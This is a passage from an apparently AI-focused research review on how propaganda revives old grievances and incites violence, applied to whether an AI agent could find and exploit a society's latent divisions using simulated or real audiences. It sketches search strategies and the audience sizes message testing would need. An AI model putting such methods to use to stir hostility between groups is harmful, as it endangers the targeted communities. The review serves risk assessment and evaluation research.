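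The spillovers may also have come from persuasion, if listeners repeated what they heard to neighbours who believed it. Yanagizawa-Drott could not separate this from coordination. Spillovers also produced only about a third of the 51,000 perpetrators he attributed to RTLM. More than half of the 51,000 were ordinary civilians, who seem to have responded only to reception in their own village.

Even those direct effects don't necessarily mean that listeners came to hate Tutsis, because RTLM gave them information they could act on without changing their opinion of their neighbours. Its presenters made it clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, and would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible because the army and militias were killing thousands of moderate Hutus. Looting was also profitable.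 One perpetrator told Hatzfeld that it was more productive than farming.

### What perpetrators said

Straus combined several kinds of imperfect evidence to examine whether RTLM caused the violence to start and whether it led ordinary people to join. His paper condenses an article he published in 2007, before Yanagizawa-Drott's study.

Straus first examined where RTLM could be heard. The genocide was national, but the station's signal apparently did not cover the whole country. A radio technician had testified at the tribunal that the two transmitters reached Kigali and parts of the south, east and west, which leaves out large areas where killing took place. He also testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. In the government data that Yanagizawa-Drott later used, it had ten times the power of the Kigali transmitter, so Straus may have underestimated the station's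 range in the west. Either way, most villages had little or no reception.

Violence began at once in some regions and took two weeks or more to reach others. Straus drew up four possible maps of RTLM's range and compared them with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes, but none clearly matched. In and around Kigali, attacks did follow broadcasts that named people or places, but the tribunal's judgment listed only about ten cases, and even 200 would have been a tiny fraction of the killing.

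He then counted inflammatory terms in the transcripts of 34 broadcasts. The most virulent broadcasts came from mid-May onwards, after most of the killing of Tutsi civilians. This is the weakest part of his case, because only four of the transcripts dated from the first month of the genocide and another eleven had no date. Richards and colleagues criticized him for not justifying this selection, and pointed to a later thesis that drew on 305 documents. But Mary Kimani, who worked with 72 transcripts, also concluded that the broadcasts became more extreme as the government lost ground.

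In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators of the genocide who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part in the attacks, 15% said yes. None named radio as the main reason he took part or the main reason the genocide happened. Most said somebody had recruited them in person. Local officials and violent young men went from house to house, or found recruits in markets, in bars and at public meetings.

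The minority who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus thought the broadcasts might have spurred on some of the most violent men, but noted that men already inclined to violence might have chosen to listen to RTLM.

Prisoners may lie about their motives, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so the low figure is easier to believe. The larger problem is that a man whose neighbour recruited him will name the neighbour, even if the neighbour was acting on what he had heard on RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott's spillovers are effects of this kind, and he cited Straus's interviews to explain them. The interviews therefore do not rule out an effect of the size he estimated, but they make it hard to believe that broadcasts drove most perpetrators to kill.

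Straus concluded that the station's effects were "marginal and conditional". He meant by "conditional" that the broadcasts' influence depended on the circumstances in Rwanda at the time. A civil war had resumed after the president's assassination, the state could mobilize people in every village, and the country had a long history of classifying people by ethnicity. Hardliners already controlled key army units and militias. RTLM made the hardliners' power visible, reinforced what local officials were saying and narrowed the choices people believed they had. Straus reached the same conclusion in a later version of the article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

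Comparing villages can't test this claim. Every village in Yanagizawa-Drott's data was in the same country during the same war, so his estimate describes only what a radio signal added under those conditions. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a 2011 blog post about an early draft of his study, made this point. The same broadcasts might have done much less in a country at peace, but we couldn't tell from his data.

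### Reception and listening

The main published critique of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), argues that radio reception in a person's home village is a poor guide to what that person heard. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses. Researchers found that men in Zambia and Kenya often took portable radios to work, and Rwandan farmers worked largely on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard.

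Danning is probably right that listening varied less from village to village than reception did, but that wouldn't normally create a false effect. Imagine that a station hostile to the Tesk covers 10% of one Orrin village and 50% of another. Because people gather where the signal is good, 40% of the first village and 60% of the second hear it. Suppose 10% more people from the second village attend an anti-Tesk rally. A researcher who relies on reception will think it took 40 extra points of audience to produce this difference, when it took only 20, so his estimate of the effect per listener will be half the true one.

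The error could create a false effect if it were connected to another cause of violence. Danning suggested a possible connection. In the two decades before the genocide, a government programme had moved many rural households to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the local terrain may have influenced which they chose. He did not show that this biased the results, and Yanagizawa-Drott's adjustments for altitude should reduce any such bias.

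Danning also tested whether RTLM reception helps to predict violence. He split the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three of them, predicted participation in the fourth, and repeated this with 100 different random splits. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participation 64.4% of the time. Without the reception data, it did so 64.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reception data didn't significantly improve separate predictions for militias and ordinary civilians either.

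This test is less damaging than it looks, because a real effect can be too small to help with prediction. Half of the 1,065 villages had a signal over no more than about a tenth of their land, and only 104 had a signal over at least half of it. Reception would therefore do little to predict differences in participation between two typical villages, even if RTLM had a strong effect in the few places with good coverage. But Yanagizawa-Drott's result for total participation was only just significant at the 5% level. A result that is so close to the threshold and also fails to improve predictions needs replication.

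Danning wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organization, in a position funded by a grant from the John Templeton Foundation. FIRE has an interest in the conclusion that hateful speech rarely causes violence. His summary on FIRE's website, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, draws a broader lesson than a study of one radio station can support, though he also says there that the finding doesn't prove the broadcasts had no effect. Danning used data and code from Yanagizawa-Drott and released his own, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the analysis.

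*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) later posed a more serious challenge. It used new data on RTLM's coverage and what the researchers describe as more accurate measures of participation. Violence was more likely to begin immediately in places with coverage, but coverage had no significant association with how many people took part. The researchers suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the killing locally.

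This result contradicts part of both earlier studies. Yanagizawa-Drott found an effect on participation, and Straus found no clear match between the station's range and the places where violence started first. If the newer measures are better, as seems likely, the figure of 51,000 perpetrators is doubtful and RTLM mainly affected the timing of the violence.

An effect on timing could still matter a great deal. In Rwanda, the state and the militias eventually brought the killing to almost every area the government held, so places that started late could catch up. Straus knew of only one commune under government control, Giti, where genocidal violence did not occur. Where the government isn't pushing for violence, a place that doesn't reach a critical mass early might never reach it. This is speculation, since no one has studied a comparable station in such a country.

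### A radio drama about reconciliation

Nobody could ethically assign villages at random to hear RTLM. Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* reports the nearest acceptable alternative, an experiment in Rwanda with a programme meant to reduce hostility. The programme, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), was a soap opera about two fictional communities whose history paralleled that of Hutus and Tutsis. Its characters included a boy and a girl from opposite sides who fell in love and started a youth coalition for peace.

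In 2004 and 2005, Paluck recruited 480 adults in 12 communities. She paired similar communities and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear the reconciliation drama and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants visited with a portable stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to the group.

The drama barely changed what people believed. Its listeners were no more likely than the others to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence, or that marriages between groups contribute to peace. If anything, they were less likely to believe that traumatized people can recover, the opposite of what the programme taught.

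The drama did change what listeners thought people should do. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance after a year of the drama. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to call it naive to trust others. Both sets of listeners reported the same high level of mistrust in their own communities, so the drama had not made them think their neighbours were more trustworthy.

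Paluck also watched what people did. At a farewell party, she gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes, and two researchers quietly took notes while the group decided how to share them. She reports that the drama's listeners dissented more openly and cooperated more.

Participants didn't repeat the programme's lessons about beliefs, which would have been as easy to repeat as its other lessons. This suggests they weren't just repeating what they had heard to please the researchers. A more important limit is that the study covered only 12 communities, all of which listened in groups to a programme the researchers had brought. People who come across a drama on their own may respond differently.

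A reconciliation drama may also affect how people think about history. In *Priming Effects of a Reconciliation Radio Drama on Historical Perspective Taking*, 842 Rwandans answered a recorded questionnaire read by either a main character from a drama or an unknown actor. Those who heard the character were more willing to consider the other group's view of the past, competed less over which group had suffered more and expressed less mistrust. They may partly have been giving the answers they thought the character would like.

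Paluck's result suggests how RTLM might have influenced people whose opinions it didn't change. Some of the perpetrators who told Straus that radio had incited them said it had communicated what the authorities wanted. A man who thinks everyone around him now expects him to join a patrol may join one, whatever he thinks of Tutsis. But Paluck studied peaceful messages ten years after the war, and hostile ones may not work the same way.

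Part of the effect may also depend on people listening together. Someone who hears a programme with neighbours knows that they heard it too. An AI agent that talks to each person in private doesn't show them what others have heard, although many fake personas might create the impression that everyone agrees.

### A division already at war

By 1993, the division between Hutus and Tutsis was already open rather than latent. Colonial authorities had put ethnicity on identity cards, and anti-Tutsi violence had broken out in 1959. A Hutu-dominated one-party state had ruled since independence in 1962, and a mainly Tutsi rebel army had invaded in 1990. RTLM's founders didn't need to search for a division or test which grievance would work. The station is a good example of instrumentalism, because people close to power used ethnicity to keep it, but we can't learn from its history whether an optimizer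 would find a division that had so far played no part in politics.

The studies also can't separate the effects of broadcasts before the genocide from the effects of those during it. Villages with good reception in April 1994 had had it since the previous July, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate combines the effects of nine months of jokes, gossip and hostile commentary with those of three months of instructions. Straus deliberately left out the earlier period, which is the closest thing in the Rwandan case to activation. If months of talk made Hutus more afraid of Tutsis throughout the country, including in places where people heard it only second-hand, a comparison of villages would miss much of the effect.

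The state's involvement makes it even harder to apply these results to a persuader that has only messages. RTLM's promise that killers would go unpunished was believable because the people making it controlled the courts and the army. Officials could also start the killing without much help from radio. Danning describes research by Omar McDoom on Maraba, a commune with poor RTLM reception. Nearly two weeks passed there without violence after the assassination. The violence began the day after Rwanda's new president visited, and within four days the killers had killed most of the local Tutsi population.

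RTLM is more informative about mobilization in a conflict already under way. Broadcasts seem to have made violence start sooner in some places, and in Kigali they directed attackers to particular people. Neither effect required listeners to change their minds. The same was true of the British petition signers, whom an AI model got to act on views they already held. Nazi radio, likewise, was most effective where antisemitism was already strong. An agent that sent messages to armed men during a war could therefore do serious harm without persuading anyone, because militias that already have a target can use a name, a place or a sign that others are ready to join them.

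## Natural experiments on old grievances and propaganda

Rwanda's division was already open, but eastern Austria's was dormant until the Freedom Party's 2005 campaign. Ochsner and Roesel could therefore compare the same villages before and after the campaign began.

They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in places that experienced something and subtracts the change over the same period in places that didn't. For example, 14% of people surveyed in the pillaged places in 1999 said they would not want Muslims as neighbours, compared with 15% elsewhere. By 2008, three years after the campaigns began, the figures were 32% and 20%. The share rose by 18 percentage points in the pillaged places and by 5 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 13 points.

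These figures come from *Mobilizing history* (Roesel and Ochsner 2020), an early presentation of the study, and are rough because the two surveys together reached only about 700 people. Hostility to Jews also seemed to rise more in the pillaged places, though that increase was smaller and could be due to chance. The surveys therefore can't show that the new hostility was specific to Muslims.

The election results are stronger evidence. Roesel and Ochsner searched maps, chronicles and local histories for records of Ottoman attacks and found them for 341 of 690 municipalities. They then compared the municipalities' results in 20 national elections, starting in 1949. As late as 2002, the Freedom Party did no better in pillaged municipalities than its earlier results there would suggest. After 2005, it gained 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points more there than elsewhere, depending on the adjustments.

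Ochsner told the American Economic Association that "one out of seven voters" in pillaged places chose the party only because its campaign linked to local history. He must have meant one in seven of the party's own voters, or 2.5 points based on its 17.5% share of the national vote in 2008. One in seven of all voters would be 14 points, many times the estimated effect. In a 2017 version of the paper, Ochsner and Roesel put the share at about one in ten of the party's votes in those places.

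### The two banks of the Danube

The pillaged villages might have differed from the others in ways that made them more receptive to any campaign against Muslims. To address this, Ochsner and Roesel compared villages on either side of the Danube. The main Ottoman army marched fairly directly to Vienna, while auxiliary troops raided the countryside. West of the city, the river stopped the raiders because it had almost no bridges or ferries. Villages just south of it were 36 to 66 percentage points more likely to have been attacked than villages just north of it.

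Roesel and Ochsner compared the two banks of the river and estimated that a history of pillage added 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points to the far-right party's vote share after 2005. East of Vienna, where the river had not separated pillaged villages from spared ones, far-right voting did not diverge between the banks.

This comparison is also imperfect, because in 2001 the Muslim share of the population was about 2 percentage points higher just south of the river than just north of it. A campaign against Muslims might have worked better on the south bank for that reason alone. But the effect also appears across the whole sample, where pillaged and other municipalities did not differ significantly in their Muslim share.

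A village's past suffering seems to have mattered only when a party connected it to a group the party was attacking at the time. The far right made no extra gains in pillaged places after the 300th anniversary of the second siege, in 1983, though the anniversary might have revived the memory. A rival right-wing party that split from the Freedom Party in 2005 did not campaign against Muslims, and it did no better in those places than elsewhere. Villages that had been in the path of Hungarian, Hussite, Swedish or Napoleonic troops did not move towards the Freedom Party after 2005 either.

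But the Freedom Party attacked Muslims and invoked the sieges at the same time, so these results can't show whether the villagers would have responded just as strongly to an anti-Muslim campaign that never mentioned history.

The party also doesn't seem to have needed to know which villages the Ottomans had pillaged. Roesel and Ochsner found no difference between pillaged villages and others in the presence or formation of local party branches. Most likely, people everywhere heard much the same campaign, and those with a local story that fit it responded more. If so, finding a fault line may take less local knowledge than it appears to, because an agent would have to identify the right theme but wouldn't need to know who remembered what.

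The Freedom Party's extra votes equaled the left-wing parties' losses, and turnout didn't change. That looks more like persuasion than mobilization, although we can't tell from village totals which individuals switched. Once one party has revived a grievance, its competitors can use it too. In 2017 and 2019, the conservative People's Party also campaigned on anti-Muslim themes and took votes from the Freedom Party in the pillaged places.

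### Revivals that nobody designed

*Collective Remembrance and Private Choice* (Fouka and Voth, 2022) describes how an economic crisis revived Greek memories of German wartime massacres. During the Second World War, German troops occupying Greece answered partisan attacks by massacring civilians and burning villages. The Greek government later estimated that these reprisals killed 11,000 to 31,000 people. In late 2009 Greece's debt crisis began, and Germany agreed to a bailout only in exchange for harsh spending cuts. Demonstrators carried pictures of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in a Nazi uniform. A bar owner told a journalist that nobody had a problem with Germany five years earlier.

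Fouka and Voth measured the reaction through car purchases. They used monthly registrations for 51 Greek prefectures from 2008 to 2014, and articles in a leading newspaper to track how heated the dispute with Germany was each month. German brands had about 26% of the market before the crisis. When the dispute was at its worst, their share fell by 4 percentage points more in a prefecture with an average history of reprisals than in one with none. In the most exposed prefecture, where German troops had attacked over 30% of the towns, it fell by 17 points more.

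The estimated effect depends on the measure of exposure. When Fouka and Voth used the share of people living in affected towns instead of the share of towns affected, the falls were 2 and 11 points.

The crisis hitting these areas harder probably does not explain the pattern, because sales of other luxury cars did not follow it. In a 2017 survey, people in towns that had suffered reprisals were also less likely to name a German car as their ideal car, which they could do whether or not they could afford one. Reprisals by Italian and Bulgarian troops had no effect on German car sales.

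Car buyers reacted almost immediately to each flare-up, and the effect on sales did not carry over into later months. The political effect lasted longer. Before the crisis, parties critical of Germany had done equally well in areas with and without reprisals. Afterwards they gained up to 3 points more in the areas with reprisals, and the gap widened over several elections.

The dispute was with a foreign government that really was imposing costs on Greeks, so it may be a poor guide to how people would treat their neighbours. Politicians, journalists and consumer groups also used the crisis to draw the parallel with the occupation. The same parallel would probably have persuaded few people in 2007, before the crisis.

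The timing matters for an agent that keeps testing messages. Suppose that in a wet year it blames the Tesk for the drowned valleys, gets no response and drops the idea. If it tries again during a drought, when Tesk officials are rationing water, the message might work. Passing a safety test in the wet year would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is safe during a drought.

Broadcasters can also stir up people they are not addressing. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border, where Serbs and Croats had fought a war that ended in 1995. Serbia's public radio stations made nationalistic programmes for listeners in Serbia, but the signal also reached some of the Croatian villages. Croats can understand the broadcasts, and many listened. In villages with reception, the vote share of extreme Croatian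 nationalist parties in 2007 was 2.3 percentage points higher, on a base of about 7%. Anti-Serb graffiti was also more common there.

Only 16 of the 139 villages had reception, so these estimates rest on few places. Two other results make them more believable. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on nationalist voting. And in an experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues randomly assigned 80 Croatian students to listen to about 15 minutes of Croatian radio, either alone or mixed with material from a neutral Serbian station or the nationalistic Serbian public station. Both groups that heard Serbian material became colder towards Serbs, and the group that heard the public station changed more. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. The public station's mix was a strong treatment because it included a song about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war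 crimes in Croatia.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the radio changed the votes of 3–4% of the people exposed to it. That is low compared with the estimates in other media studies, but those studies mostly measured effects on the intended audience.

An agent could do this kind of damage without any effect on its score. Suppose an agent working for a Tesk candidate finds that Tesk voters like messages praising the engineers who built the reservoir. Orrin voters see the messages too and become angrier at the Tesk, but the agent's score counts only Tesk votes. Anyone who evaluated the agent only by its effect on its target audience would miss the harm.

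### Which places respond

Many Austrian municipalities commemorate the Ottoman attacks with plaques, street names and coats of arms. Fouka and Voth tested in Greece whether such commemoration has an effect. Since the 1990s, Greek towns that suffered badly in the occupation have been able to apply for official "martyr" status, which brings no money. The committee that awards it seems to have followed a rule of thumb, because the chance of success jumps for towns that lost at least half their buildings. A town that lost 52% probably suffered about as much as one that lost 48%, so the title depends partly on luck.

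The German share of the car market fell more in prefectures with more martyr towns, even among prefectures that had suffered as many reprisals. At the height of the dispute, it fell by 5.7 points in the average prefecture with martyr towns. Fouka and Voth had car sales data only for whole prefectures, so they couldn't directly compare the town at 52% with the town at 48%.

Places that had suffered reprisals but had neither martyr status nor a memorial showed no distinctive change in their votes after the crisis. The reprisals apparently were not enough to shift votes without some public reminder of them. In martyr towns, people whose families came from elsewhere were about as likely to blame Germany as people with local roots, which suggests that they learned the history from schools and ceremonies and not only from relatives. Memorials are weaker evidence than martyr status, because a town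 that chooses to build one may already be more patriotic.

An agent collecting old grievances could therefore narrow its search to those people still commemorate. This doesn't mean commemoration is a mistake. Fouka and Voth did not compare kinds of ceremony, and some may leave less resentment than others.

### Backlash

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that the same propaganda could have opposite effects in different places. They used two changes in what German radio broadcast. In 1929 the democratic government began broadcasting political programmes that favoured its own side, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The Nazis took control of radio after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Adena and colleagues predicted reception from transmitter locations and terrain, as Yanagizawa-Drott did in Rwanda.

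Whether radio helped or hurt the Nazis depended on who controlled it. "Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that radio cost the party 4.1 points in the 1930 election and won it 2.9 points in March 1933, when the Nazis had controlled radio for only five weeks.

Elections no longer meant anything in the later 1930s, so for those years Adena and colleagues looked at what ordinary Germans did to Jews. They counted antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations to concentration camps before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by members of the public. Both were higher on average where people could hear Nazi radio. The effect was largest in places with a history of antisemitism, measured either by attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 or by how many people voted for extreme nationalists in 1924.

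In places with a sizable Jewish community but little history of antisemitism, radio reduced letters and deportations. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners there did not believe the propaganda and thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it. Some may have resisted, for example by hiding Jews.

They also argue that the backlash helps show how the propaganda worked. If radio had only told people that they could attack Jews without punishment, it might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but it should not have reduced hostile acts there. At least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other. The argument is persuasive for the tolerant towns, but in the antisemitic ones, radio might still have worked mainly by giving permission to people who already hated Jews.

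A fourteenth-century pogrom is a remote indicator of what people thought in the 1930s. Reassuringly, the 1924 vote, a much more recent measure, also predicted where the propaganda would work best. The letters and deportations do not measure opinion directly, so the evidence for backlash is more about people's actions than their beliefs.

An average can hide this kind of split. Suppose a message about the drowned valleys reaches two equally large groups of Orrin towns, and 20% of households in each group already refuse to shop with the Tesk. The message raises that share to 30% in the first group and lowers it to 10% in the second. The average is still 20%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the message had no effect. An agent scored on the average would also gain nothing from the message, unless it could tell the two groups apart.

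Propaganda may not always work best where memories of a war are strongest. In Croatia, Serbian radio tended to have a smaller effect on voting in villages that had played an important role in the war or had more people disabled by it. DellaVigna and colleagues think people there were already so nationalistic that the radio added little.

The two findings may be compatible because they concern different kinds of behaviour. A party can gain votes only from people who don't already support it, but letters to *Der Stürmer* and denunciations probably came mostly from people who were already hostile. A vivid memory might therefore leave fewer people to persuade but more people ready to mobilize. The British petition experiment found a similar split, although nobody has tested this explanation on old grievances.

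Serbian radio may also have pushed some Croats the other way. The moderate nationalist party lost votes in villages with reception, and the Social Democrats, the party most neutral towards Serbia, gained votes in some analyses. But the students in the experiment ranked the Social Democrats lower after hearing Serbian radio, so the evidence for backlash is much weaker here than in Germany.

### Failed attempts

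In Austria, Greece and Croatia, people remembered past violence, something in the present made that memory relevant, and the response was much stronger in some places than in others. The response was also uneven in Nazi Germany, but antisemitism was hardly dormant there by the late 1930s, when it was state policy. The pattern is plausible and the comparisons behind it are fairly careful, but researchers chose these cases partly because something had visibly happened in them.

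*Careless Whisper* (May and Czymara, 2024) gives some broader support, drawing on surveys of more than 135,000 people in 26 countries rather than on one famous campaign. Many Europeans have exclusionary ideas of who belongs to their nation, but relatively few vote for the far right. The study found that such ideas affect far-right voting only when political elites activate them through the way they talk. This finding may exaggerate what politicians can do, because they may talk this way mostly where they expect voters to like it.

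Nobody has counted the failed attempts, so publication bias could make reviving a grievance look far easier than it is. Suppose politicians try to revive 200 old grievances and succeed with 10. Researchers publish studies of all 10 successes but only 5 of the failures, because a study of a campaign that changed nothing is less interesting and harder to publish. Someone who read all 15 studies would think such attempts work two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 5%. Many failures would leave almost no record, since a politician who tries a theme at a few rallies and gets no applause will drop it.

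The null results in these studies do not fill the gap. Villages that Swedish troops had passed through showed no reaction, but the Freedom Party hadn't campaigned against Swedes, so this was not a failed attempt to provoke one.

The comparisons could also understate a campaign's effect, because they measure only the difference between places and miss any effect that a national campaign has everywhere. Hostility to Muslims rose from 15% to 20% in the Austrian places that the Ottomans had not pillaged. The campaign may have caused some of that rise, since all Austrians learn about the sieges, but the comparison subtracts all of it.

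Researchers could do much more to account for the failed campaigns missing from the evidence. Roesel and Ochsner classified the slogans of the Freedom Party and its predecessor back to 1949. Someone could do the same for every party in several countries, mark each campaign that invoked an old wrong before looking at its results, and then measure what happened in the places where people remembered that wrong. This would give the first estimate of how often human politicians succeed in exploiting old grievances, and a baseline for judging an AI agent.

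## Whether models can locate a society's divisions

The people who ran the Freedom Party's campaign were Austrians, who learn about the sieges of Vienna at school. An AI agent would need another source of knowledge about a country, which could be its model's training data, the reactions of real audiences, or trials with a simulated population.

Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes accounts of the sieges, and a language model trained on it could probably list most of the old grievances of any well-documented country. The data may also include information that would help narrow the list, such as census figures and descriptions of memorials. But people rarely write about a quiet division as a present-day problem, so most of the material on the Orrin and the Tesk would be school history. That history would not show that the drowned valleys could swing an election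 while an equally well-documented quarrel over grazing land could not. No published study is known to have tested whether models can tell these two kinds of grievance apart.

An agent that sends messages to real people and counts the responses doesn't need any history. It could even find a division that nobody has written about, as long as one of its messages happens to touch on it. The difficulty is the number of people this takes. A common rule of thumb for comparing two messages is

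people needed per message ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual success rate and d is the difference the agent needs to detect. If messages about the valleys win over 60% of voters and other messages win 50%, about 400 people per message are enough. But the Freedom Party's extra gain in the pillaged municipalities was less than 2 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 10,000 people per message, so trying out 50 grievances would take half a million. A large platform has that many users, while a local campaign does not. The trial also does some of the damage itself, because people have to read a divisive message before they can respond to it.

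Simulated populations avoid both problems, since an agent can cheaply test thousands of messages on them without upsetting anyone. But they can reveal a latent division only if the model or the personas already contain it in some form. Nearly all the relevant research concerns this third source.

### How survey answers become a population

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built their population from randomly chosen respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters. They turned each respondent's answers into a persona, a written description that tells a language model whom to play. It covered age, income, religion, state, hobbies, party, vote and political leanings. The survey also asks people to rate politicians, parties and other groups from 0 to 100. The persona described the character as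 hating any person or group the respondent rated 10 or less, and loving any they rated 90 or more.

They then put 500 of these characters on an imitation of Twitter for 5,000 steps. A character read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted, it decided whether to follow the author. The researchers kept the platform the same and removed political statements from the personas in three stages, first the loves and hates, then the party, and then the 2020 vote. The characters kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they considered important.

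One of their measures was the E-I index:

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

An index of −1 means complete segregation. With the full personas, the network was close to −1, because almost no character followed anyone from the other party. Removing statements from the personas raised the share of cross-party ties towards 21.5%, the share in a real Twitter network of US legislators, which corresponds to an index of −0.57. Removing only the loves and hates did not change who followed whom. The largest shift came from removing the party statement as well. That brought Republican characters near the real figure, but Democratic characters got near it only after the statement about their vote was also removed.

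Removing the same statements only from the public profiles that other characters saw made little difference, so the segregation came mostly from the instructions each character received about itself. The main results used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, but three other models behaved similarly.

No version of the personas matched the real data on every measure. The full personas exaggerated the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 15 points out of 100, compared with the same respondents' survey answers. Removing the loves and hates corrected this but left the network segregated. With all three layers removed, 46% of Democratic characters said they would follow a Republican, while in a real network of people who follow politicians, 33% of liberals followed conservatives. The real networks are imperfect benchmarks, since legislators and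 the people who follow them are probably more partisan than most people.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration arises because surveys record where people stand but often not how much they care. A woman who rates a party 5 out of 100 may go months without thinking about politics, but the model simulating her has her hatred of that party in its instructions for everything it does.

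They also told half the characters that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This did not reduce political polarization. But as the political statements disappeared, the characters began to divide over soccer, though never as sharply as they had over party. An agent searching this population for fault lines could have found one that the researchers had introduced.

The same method can also hide a division. If pollsters think the drowned valleys no longer matter, they won't ask about them, and no persona will mention them. The simulated Orrin might then seem indifferent to the reservoir even if half of the real Orrin are still angry about it. Alternatively, the model might fill the gap from its training data and make every Orrin persona as bitter as the most bitter Orrin writer, in which case the agent would have found a stereotype.

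### Six models, one debate

The choice of model also matters. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran the same debate with six models. Ten characters spent 20 rounds discussing subsidies for electric cars and answered six survey questions after each round. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured disagreement as the standard deviation, which started at 0.47.

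After 20 rounds it had fallen to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher using either of the first two models would have reported that discussion produces consensus, while one using either of the others would have reported lasting disagreement.

Discussion does not explain all of the change in disagreement. When characters answered the survey repeatedly without hearing from each other, disagreement rose to 0.60 among GPT-4.1's characters and fell to 0.14 among Claude Opus 5's.

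Lasting camps appeared mainly when the researchers supplied them. In one version, they gave the characters group labels that matched their opinions and told them what each group thought. GPT-4.1's population ended more divided than it began, while the other models' populations held steady or converged. In another version, they used five firm supporters of subsidies and five firm opponents. GPT-4.1's two camps stayed apart, and its supporters became more extreme. In Claude Opus 5's population, 20% of the characters switched sides and another 20% became neutral. When every character started neutral, no population polarized.

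Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore limit their claims to how simulations maintain or amplify divisions. Activation falls between their neutral start and their committed camps, because the Orrin and the Tesk have group identities but don't yet vote on them. The results of simulating that situation could depend heavily on whether the designer wrote "Orrin" into the personas. The study covered only two economic issues, the other being a four-day working week, and all the debates were in English. Characters might behave differently in an argument about religion or a past massacre.

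### Instructions that give away the answer

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, characters unaware of the experiment's purpose, and realism, meaning comparison with data from human societies. Of the simulations, 91.1% broke at least one requirement and only 14 met all six.

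The auditors showed the simulations' instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models and fewer papers. More capable models may therefore be worse subjects in this respect. A model that recognizes an experiment on ethnic conflict could reproduce the published result from its training data, even if the people being simulated would act differently.

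The auditors also reran five published experiments. In one, characters had been told to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share who believed a false news story fell from 56% to 33%. Another experiment had tested whether characters follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the instructions listed everyone's friends and enemies, 61% of groups of three fitted the rule. That share fell to 34% when the characters had to work out these relationships from conversation and the other flaws were corrected.

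These reruns don't show how often published results would fail, because the auditors chose experiments that broke their rules. One of the five, on how friendship networks grow, gave much the same result after the corrections. The auditors also used models to judge whether instructions steered the characters too much, and those judgments agreed only moderately with human ones. The problem is still serious for anyone simulating a group conflict, because a persona instruction such as "you resent the Tesk" builds in the hostility that the simulation is supposed to test for.

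### Reactions to a message

To find a usable fault line, an agent needs its simulated audience to react to messages roughly as people would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly credit replies that changed their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

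Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded about 42% of the people but only 24% of the models. A simulated audience might therefore underrate a message about drowned valleys, which would steer an agent away from old grievances. But only about 60 replies, or 1% of the sample, were purely emotional, so this difference is uncertain.

The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, which complicates the search for convergence. If ten agents practise on simulated audiences and all settle on the drowned valleys, they may have done so because their audiences share an error, and real Orrin voters might not care about the valleys.

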